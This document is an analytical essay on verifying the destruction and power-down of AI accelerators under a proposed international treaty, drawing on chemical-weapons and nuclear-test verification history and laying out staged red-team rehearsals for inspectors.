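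Some accelerators will fail the timed test because they are broken. The draft treaty counts these as working until they are destroyed, so a host that has to destroy a fixed number will naturally start with them. A host with a million accelerators, 50,000 of them broken, could meet a tenth of a 50% cut without losing any working capacity. The parties could close this loophole by counting only accelerators that pass the timed test toward the cut. The host would still have to shred the broken ones, because the repair trade could get many of them working again.

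Next, the host's technicians remove the disks and any other parts that keep data without power, while the inspectors watch without touching. The host could try to smuggle accelerators out in the crates with the disks, perhaps under a cover that it says protects secrets. To avoid arguments about what is in the crates, the host can shred the disks on site in its own shredder. If it insists on taking them away, the inspectors can X-ray the crates.

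The technicians then lift out the accelerators and remove the heat sinks. A swap is easiest at this point, because a technician is holding a loose module and may have a replacement hidden under the bench. The inspectors should search the work area beforehand and read each serial number again once the module is out. With the heat sink removed, they can also read the markings on the package.

A host could rig a shredder with a hidden chute that diverts modules into a box. To check for this, inspectors can look inside the empty machine, then feed in a few marked metal pieces of their own and confirm that all the fragments come out. During the run, a camera records each module's serial number just before it drops into the shredder. If the host diverted modules after the test with marked pieces, it would have to replace the missing scrap, or the residue would weigh too little.

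Inspectors can compare the weight of the modules that go in with the weight of what comes out, much as inspectors at chemical weapons plants compare what goes in with what is left, but lost material can hide a diversion. Suppose that 1,000 modules go in, each weighing 1 kilogram without its heat sink, and 990 kilograms come out. The missing 10 kilograms might be dust in the filters, or the host might have diverted ten modules. The inspectors can weigh the filters too, and both sides should agree on an acceptable loss in advance. A good scale might be accurate to a kilogram, but a loss of even half a percent could hide five modules.

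Dummies of the right weight would pass this check. The silicon in an H100 weighs only about 3 grams, so leaving it out would barely change the total. To find dummies, inspectors could examine random fragments of computing chips under a microscope, where the wiring of an H100 looks different from that of an older or cheaper chip. If 5% of the modules were dummies with other chips inside, a sample of 60 fragments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from a dummy. Dummies with no chip would be harder to notice, because silicon is brittle and some of it turns to dust, so inspectors would expect some to be missing. Nobody has published a trial of this sampling method on accelerator scrap, though one would be inexpensive.

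Finally, the inspectors check that the serial numbers from the racks, the workbench and the shredder's camera match, and that the mass agrees within the allowed loss. If so, they sign the certificate and move the 1,000 accelerators to a list of destroyed ones. An H100 keeps the same private key for life, so if an accelerator on that list ever passes an identity check, inspectors will know that the host cheated or that someone has copied the accelerator's key.

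### A million accelerators

Inspectors could follow the same steps for a million accelerators, but the host would first have to decide how much of each server to destroy. A million H100s fill 125,000 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 16,000 tonnes in total. That is a lot of material to keep under inspection, though it is a small fraction of the 62 million tonnes of electronics that the world threw away in 2022.

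The comparison below assumes that the host runs ten shredders for 16 hours a day, and that each can cut a tonne an hour down to 5 millimeters. It also assumes that 100 pairs of technicians work the same 16 hours, and that each pair needs an hour to remove the eight modules from a server.

| | Whole servers | Modules only |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to shred | 16,250 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Truckloads, at 20 tonnes each | 813 | 50 |
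| Time to remove the modules | None | 78 days |
| Time to shred | 102 days | 6 days |

Shredding only the modules cuts the mass to be shredded by about 94%, but the work takes nearly as long as shredding whole servers because removing the modules is slow. More technicians would speed up removal, and more shredders would speed up the shredding of whole servers. The assumed shredder speed matters much more for whole servers, since their steel cases are hard on blades that cut this finely. At a quarter of that speed, shredding whole servers would take more than a year. Shredding the modules would take 25 days, still much less time than the technicians need to remove them.

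Separate modules are also easier to inspect. When a whole server drops into a shredder, inspectors cannot see whether all eight accelerators are inside, unless they have just checked it and sealed the lid. With modules, ten shredding lines working over the 78 days would each take about 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which is enough time to read a serial number and glance at the chip. The host could also drill each module at the data center. At two minutes per module, 100 drill presses would need about three weeks, and they could run while technicians were still removing other modules.

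The main drawback is that the host keeps 125,000 servers with working processors, power supplies and network cards. It could use them for ordinary computing, which makes the agreement cheaper, but they would also be ready for any accelerators it had hidden or could buy. A reasonable compromise is to also destroy the large board that connects the eight accelerators in each server. The host would keep most of the useful equipment but would need to replace this specialized board before installing new accelerators.

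None of this work costs much compared with the hardware. Removing the modules would take 250,000 hours of labor, or about $12.5 million at $50 an hour, while replacing the accelerators would cost about $30 billion.

### What destruction gains and what it costs

The strongest reason to destroy accelerators is that the inspectors' job ends once the destruction is certified. If accelerators stay in permitted use, inspectors have to keep checking them for as long as the site operates, and if they are only powered down, the host can restart them.

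Another argument for destruction is that governments will probably find it easier while there are fewer accelerators. Forethought points out that governments can add computing capacity later if they need it, but would be very reluctant to destroy a huge stock once their economies depended on it. Forethought cites NVIDIA's successful lobbying against US export controls on its chips as an early sign of the resistance to destroying them.

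The economic loss is still large. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At that price, destroying half of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would write off about $300 billion of equipment. Old accelerators would be worth less because they wear out and fall behind newer models, but the loss would also include the services they could still have provided. Surplus warheads have little civilian use apart from their uranium, whereas an accelerator can run an approved medical model or translate documents until it fails. American companies would expect compensation, and Scher and colleagues note that the US government must pay for private property it takes for public purposes.

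Destroying declared accelerators also makes hidden ones more important. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which would be 10% of the country's training capacity. If China kept all of these hidden and destroyed 90% of the rest, it would have 10 hidden units and 9 declared ones for every 100 units of original capacity, so smuggled chips would make up more than half of what was left. On the higher estimates that Kellerman mentions, their share would rise from 40% to 87%.

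The cut would not make those 140,000 chips more capable, but their owner would have far fewer competitors. A secret site adds little to either country's strength while both have millions of accelerators, but it could put one country well ahead once both have given up nearly all of them. Better software would also make the site more capable each year. If the two sides had only powered down their accelerators, the honest one could respond by switching its own back on.

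### How soon new production replaces the loss

A cut in the stock achieves little if factories keep making accelerators. Suppose that the world's computing capacity doubles every nine months, roughly the recent pace. If *d* is the share of the stock that the parties destroy, and factories carry on as planned, new production makes up the loss after

9 × log₂(1 + *d*) months

Factories would replace the lost capacity in about 5.3 months after a 50% cut, in 8.3 months after a 90% cut, and in only nine months if every accelerator in the world were destroyed.

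Even if production stopped growing, the stock would recover quickly. At that doubling rate, factories add capacity equal to about 7.7% of the stock each month, so production held at that level would replace a destroyed half in 6.5 months. Cutting production to a tenth of that level would extend this to about five and a half years, and the stock might not recover at all, because the surviving accelerators would also wear out. If a fifth of them wore out each year, the losses would roughly equal the new supply, and capacity would stay near half of its original level.

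The draft treaty would let its governing council impose such a cap. Factories could make enough chips to replace aging ones and allow a modest expansion, but any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that halting production would be simple because so few key suppliers would need monitoring. A cap would be harder politically, since the chip industry would lose sales every year after its customers had already lost accelerators.

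A cap would also have to cover unassembled parts. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million memory stacks before export bans took effect, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators. Huawei has presumably used many of them since. A similar store of memory and computing chips would not appear in a register of accelerators, but a packaging plant could turn it into finished accelerators after the shredding. Inspectors should count these parts in the baseline inventory and have the host destroy a matching share.

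Some researchers would replace the destroyed accelerators with safer ones. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a "hardwired pause", a plan Krueger wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. These would replace the existing stock and preserve much of the economic value. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If there were 20 million chips, fewer than 20,000 would be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten's public tracing would leave about a million missing, so the plan relies on governments finding far more than outside researchers can.

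The replacement chips do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips specialized for inference could become a useful safeguard in one to four years. They warn that some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be used for training without much effort, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at it. Until those chips were ready, a host that shredded its old accelerators would have nothing to replace them. It might reasonably prefer to keep the old ones sealed and switched off, and destroy each batch only when its replacements arrived.

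## Rehearsing the checks at a working data center

No published exercise has yet tested whether inspectors can catch a host that secretly restarts accelerators, swaps them in transit or shreds decoys in their place. The parties to an agreement would want to run such an exercise before relying on the checks. A working data center is the best place for it, because many of the difficulties will come from repair crews, faulty meters and locked doors, which planners easily overlook.

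A rehearsal should measure how often inspectors catch false claims, how often they doubt true ones, how long each check takes, and what they learn that they should not. Inspectors can do well on any one of these at the expense of the others. For example, they can catch every false claim by rejecting all claims. If they can open every disk and question every engineer, the host will rarely fool them, but it will refuse further inspections.

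### Trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

The governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention had to decide whether inspectors could demand to see any suspicious site at short notice, even a military base. Several held trials of these "challenge inspections" at home to find out what inspectors would see.

Britain completed six trial inspections at government-owned sites in two years, a defense minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The trials tested whether inspectors could confirm that a site was doing nothing prohibited without learning its secrets. Britain sent its analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), to the negotiators in Geneva that July. Other governments filed shorter papers, such as Egypt's *Report on the national trial inspection* (1990), so countries could learn from each other's trials.

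At the most sensitive sites, Britain tried random selective access, in which inspectors see only some of the buildings or rooms, chosen at random. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that, after four trials at military sites, Britain concluded that inspectors could effectively check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. East Germany, which described its own trial in *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990), proposed that inspectors begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if doubts remained. The United States tested that approach in two trials.

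The finished treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, lists random selective access as one way a host may manage inspectors' access. It also limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

Random selection works well only when the rooms are alike. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes a hypothetical inspection in which inspectors may enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If they chose at random and one room held something forbidden, they would miss it two times out of three. Some of the experts discussing the case wanted inspectors to walk past all the open doors before choosing. Random selection suits a hall full of identical racks much better than it suits a laboratory.

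Many of the lessons were about people. When British hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them. At one commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks. Checking only large trucks would leave a serious gap at a data center, because accelerators fit in a car. In a Brazilian trial, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

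The trials provide little evidence about how often a real violation would escape detection. The British trials tested whether an honest site could show it was honest, and the teams had only about ten people. Tucker expected that a large military or industrial site could need far more people. Governments also had no real case to compare with the trials, since none had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years.

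### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it. Officials said they could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could estimate an explosion's size to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

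The US government preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The US government estimated that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The method required the Soviet Union to let American technicians work near its bombs.

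The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The meeting led to a plan for one explosion at each country's test site, which both sides would measure. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

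The Nevada test produced a false alarm. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned size. The State Department insisted that the test had complied.

If 95% of readings fall within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield, a 140-kiloton explosion will read above 150 kilotons about 30% of the time. An instrument working as specified could therefore make an honest host appear to have broken the limit. The parties need to agree on a margin of error before taking any readings, or they will argue about it afterwards.

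An earlier mistake in estimating the size of Soviet tests caused more trouble. Rock under the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so American analysts had to correct their estimates downward. To avoid underestimating the tests, they made only about half the correction the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame that choice for the repeated American accusations from 1981 to 1990 that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the limit.

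On the day of the second explosion, the US government declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unobtrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). In June 1990, the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed each side to use this kind of measurement at the other's tests above 50 kilotons. It also provided for seismic readings from stations inside the testing country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with bringing about the treaty's ratification that December.

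van der Vink and Paine are less impressed. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled in advance, so it can't detect a secret test. They argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban promoted it partly for that reason, and used the long debate over accuracy to delay further limits. The US government also refused to release the measured size of the Soviet explosion, although Moscow had agreed to publication, so outside scientists could not use it to check their own methods. Anyone planning an exercise with accelerators should settle the pass marks and the rules for publishing results before it begins.

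The 1988 tests measured the accuracy of instruments at sites where neither side was trying to cheat. A rehearsal for AI hardware also has to include deliberately false claims.

### How much a clean result proves

If a referee plants 30 false claims and the inspectors catch all of them, the result rules out a miss rate above about 10% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a lower one. As with random sampling, inspectors with a true miss rate of *m* will catch all *n* planted claims with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 30 claims and a miss rate of 9.5%, this probability is 5%. When the inspectors catch every planted claim, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on the miss rate.

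| False claims planted | Highest plausible miss rate if inspectors catch them all | The same if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The same arithmetic applies to false accusations. If inspectors clear 30 true claims in a rehearsal without a mistake, their real rate of false accusations could still be almost 10%. At that rate, if they checked 1,000 claims under a treaty and only ten were false, they might accuse honest hosts 94 times while catching those ten. A government that saw that record might well ignore the next accusation.

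As in sampling, the attempts also have to be independent. Planting thirty copies of one decoy mostly tests whether inspectors can recognize that decoy. The people planting the false claims should vary their methods, and the report should list what they tried.

### Five stages

Testing everything at once in a live hall would be expensive, and many of the failures would be ones that organizers could have found with a few boxes and a seal. A sensible program would begin cheaply and become more realistic:

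| Stage | Equipment | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top | Plans, sample records and a referee | Find gaps in the rules |
| Dummy hardware | Empty servers and electric heaters in racks | Test seals, cameras, meters and searches |
| Retired accelerators | 600 modules due for scrap | Test identification and destruction |
| One live hall | 1,024 H100s in 32 racks | Test all the checks amid normal work |
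| Joint exercise | One hall in each of two rival states | See whether the checks work without trust |

Tucker's workshop is a good model for the table-top stage. It brought together 28 experts from eight countries to discuss an inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex in an imaginary country. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but each of the two airlines flying there had room for only ten passengers per flight. A table-top exercise about accelerators should include similar practical problems. For example, if a seal alarm goes off at three in the morning, someone needs the authority to unlock the hall.

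Heaters are good substitutes for running servers in a rehearsal. A 30-kilowatt heater looks much like a rack of H100s on a meter or an infrared camera, and no data is lost if it trips a breaker. Builders already put heaters in racks to test the power and cooling of new halls.

The first rehearsal that actually destroys chips can use retired accelerators. A company might donate V100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, but these lack the signing key that inspectors would use to identify an H100. The batch should therefore include some H100s that have failed or are close to failing.

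The 1988 arrangement is worth copying for the last stage. Each state would host once and inspect once, and both would take their own measurements of the same events. Neither state would then have to accept tougher treatment than it could demand of the other.

### The site, the teams and the bill

The live hall should have its own power feed and cooling loop, so a mistake can't shut down the rest of the building. The host moves its customers' work elsewhere and erases the disks. It also clears a second building a short drive away to serve as the approved site.

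Four teams take part. A host crew of 12 runs the hall and escorts visitors. Twelve inspectors check the claims with their own meters, seals and cameras. A red team of six, working secretly for the host, creates the false claims. Six referees from outside both organizations decide which claims will be false, watch the red team at work, and settle disputes.

The referees draw up a list of 30 false and 30 true claims for each scenario, in random order, and deposit a sealed copy before the exercise starts so that nobody can change it later. The inspectors don't see the list or learn the proportion of false claims. If they knew that rack 14 was the false one, they would go straight to it, and the exercise would not test whether they could detect a false claim. Even knowing that each batch contained one decoy would help too much, because they would keep looking until they found it. They would also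 never face an honest host, so the exercise could not measure how often they make false accusations.

Under a real treaty, most claims would probably be true, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it. Airports deal with this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. A long exercise could similarly follow the main test with several weeks in which false claims are rare.

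Only the referees and the red team need to know which claims are false. The host's escorts should not know, because an escort who does may walk a little faster past a rack that a false claim covers, and an alert inspector will notice.

**Access.** The rehearsal should use the access rules that the parties expect to put in the treaty. Inspectors might be allowed to enter the hall at any hour with an escort, test any rack for voltage, and photograph seals but not screens. The host could cover sensitive equipment if it offered another way to check what was underneath. To measure what inspectors learn, the referees can plant 20 invented secrets, such as a customer's name on a crate or a password on a whiteboard. Afterwards the inspectors list everything they noticed. They should be rewarded for a long list, since otherwise they might not report everything they saw.

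The red team may deceive people but must not create real hazards. If it wants to power a rack from a lighting circuit, a licensed electrician should build the connection in advance with a proper breaker. The exercise must not involve fire alarms or emergency exits. Any participant can stop the exercise with an agreed word, and the referees record the time.

At $30,000 each, the hall's accelerators would cost about $31 million to replace. Ordinary insurance may not cover damage by people the owner invited to tamper with its equipment, and opening servers could void the manufacturer's warranty. The sponsor should promise in writing to pay for damage and for customers' losses if the hall reopens late. Both sides should test every accelerator beforehand. If 5% fail in a normal year, about three of the 1,024 would fail in any 20 days of use, and without a test the host might blame the inspectors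 for those failures.

The power-down trials need the hall for 20 days. If the accelerators would otherwise rent for $2 an hour each, the host loses about $1 million. Paying 36 people $1,000 a day for two months adds about $2.2 million. The total of about $3.2 million is roughly the price of 100 new H100s, and far less than the cost of the hardware that an agreement would cover. The host could avoid much of the lost rent by holding the exercise just before it replaces the hall's accelerators.

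### A powered-down hall with one rack restarted

The host opens the breakers on all 32 racks, and the inspectors seal the breakers and install monitoring equipment. The next 20 days are divided into 60 eight-hour periods. In 30 of them, the red team restarts a rack of 32 accelerators, or sometimes only two of its servers, which together hold the draft treaty's threshold of 16 accelerators. The team might close a breaker and fit a copied seal, run a cable from the next hall, or wheel in a battery and play an old recording to the camera.

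In the other 30 periods, the referees should arrange innocent disturbances, such as a plumber replacing a pump or a cleaner knocking a camera. An empty hall would make the inspectors' job too easy.

The referees record how long the first alarm takes to sound after current starts flowing, and how long an inspector then takes to reach the right rack. They also note what each instrument would have detected on its own, so the parties can see which instruments they could do without.

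To pass, the inspectors must receive an alarm within one hour and find the rack within four hours in all 30 cases. They may wrongly accuse the host at most once, not counting alarms that they investigate and explain. The one-hour limit is set for the largest sites, where 100,000 restarted H100s would reach the draft treaty's training cap in about seven hours.

### A shipment with swapped modules

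The teams make 60 short truck journeys between the two buildings, each carrying four servers and 32 H100s borrowed from the hall. On 30 of these journeys, the red team replaces between one and four modules with dummies or weaker accelerators. It makes ten swaps before loading, ten on the road and ten after arrival.

A red team of six is unlikely to extract an H100's private key, but a state might. The referees can simulate an extracted key by telling the inspectors that a dummy has passed its identity check. The inspectors then have to catch the dummy with the seals or the timed test.

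Some legitimate shipments also have faults, such as a module that broke on the way, a seal that tore on a rough road, or a serial number with two digits reversed. The inspectors have to tell these faults from fraud.

The referees measure how many shipments the inspectors correctly reject, whether they pick out the right modules, and how long each truck waits. To pass, the inspectors must reject every shipment with a swap before its accelerators go into service, or catch the swap within a day if it happens later. They must also clear at least 29 of the 30 honest shipments, each within eight hours. A week-long check might catch more, but at that pace a large move would take years.

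### A destruction batch with decoys

The 600 retired modules go to the shredder in 60 batches of ten. Thirty batches contain one or two decoys. Some decoys are cases with steel plates inside, some are older accelerators with new labels, and the hardest to spot are genuine boards without their computing chips. Many of the real modules no longer work, so inspectors can't reject a module just because it fails to start.

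The inspectors either sign or refuse to sign a certificate for each batch. They pass if they refuse all 30 batches that contain decoys and no more than one of the others. The referees count decoys found before shredding separately from those found in the fragments, because by the time anyone examines the fragments, a real host could have moved the missing accelerators across the country.

After the inspectors sign the last certificate, the red team produces every accelerator it kept, and the referees compare the serial numbers with those on the certificates. Any of these accelerators that the inspectors certified as destroyed counts as a miss, even if the paperwork looks correct.

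### What companies have piloted

By late 2026 two companies had begun pilots on AI hardware, both mainly about checking that the hardware is used only in permitted ways. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of traffic recording and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Amodo cites the 1988 experiment as an inspiration.

The other pilot comes closer to a proper rehearsal. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting monitoring equipment to two H100 servers, 16 accelerators in all, in a research institute's working cluster. The institute's red team writes its own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The team will try to forge identity reports, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on publication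 rules that require them to publish failures too. Lucid has given itself 18 months and has not yet reported results.

One of Lucid's targets is to detect an unauthorized change in the accelerators' location, which is part of the claim about moving them. The target does not specify how many attempts the red team should make, and if Lucid caught a single attempt, its true miss rate could still be as high as 95%. Another target is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be useful for 16 accelerators, but at a site with 100,000, the same error could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid warns that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up.

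Public money supports at least part of this work. A government funds the institute that hosts Lucid's testbed, and Amodo describes the red team as government-funded. Neither company says who pays for the rest of its pilot.

Neither pilot tests whether a hall stays powered down or whether inspectors can confirm destruction. Those checks need less new technology than the ones the pilots cover, so organizers could start testing them soon. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free use of a caged area in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The cage has one cabinet and accelerators aren't guaranteed, but that is enough for trials with seals and heaters.

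### The trouble with friendly exercises

Exercises may make inspection look easier than it is. Participants in the British trials worked for the same government as the staff at the sites they visited, and in 1988 both superpowers wanted the experiment to succeed. When Norwegian inspectors repeated an exercise with a British host that put security first, they couldn't produce a workable plan. A host that volunteers its data hall and hopes the project will be praised is unlikely to resist the inspectors much.

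This is a good reason to distrust a successful exercise with a cooperative host, but a failed one is still informative. If inspectors miss a restarted rack even when the host's staff are helping them, they will do no better against a hostile state. Early exercises are therefore most useful for finding what doesn't work.

Organizers can also make the exercises more adversarial. The most important step is to use an independent red team, as in Lucid's testbed. The sponsor could pay the team a bonus for each false claim that the inspectors accept, and replace its members after each stage so that they don't become attached to the system. Some security specialists will worry that cheats could learn what works from the published results, so the organizers can fix the faults first and publish a few months later, as software companies usually do.

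Rival states would test inspectors hardest, but they would have a reason to hide their best methods of cheating. A government that could forge the other side's seals would be unlikely to give up that advantage by using it in a rehearsal. The miss rate in a joint exercise is therefore likely to be lower than in real inspections, and negotiators should allow for this when they decide how many undetected accelerators they can safely tolerate.
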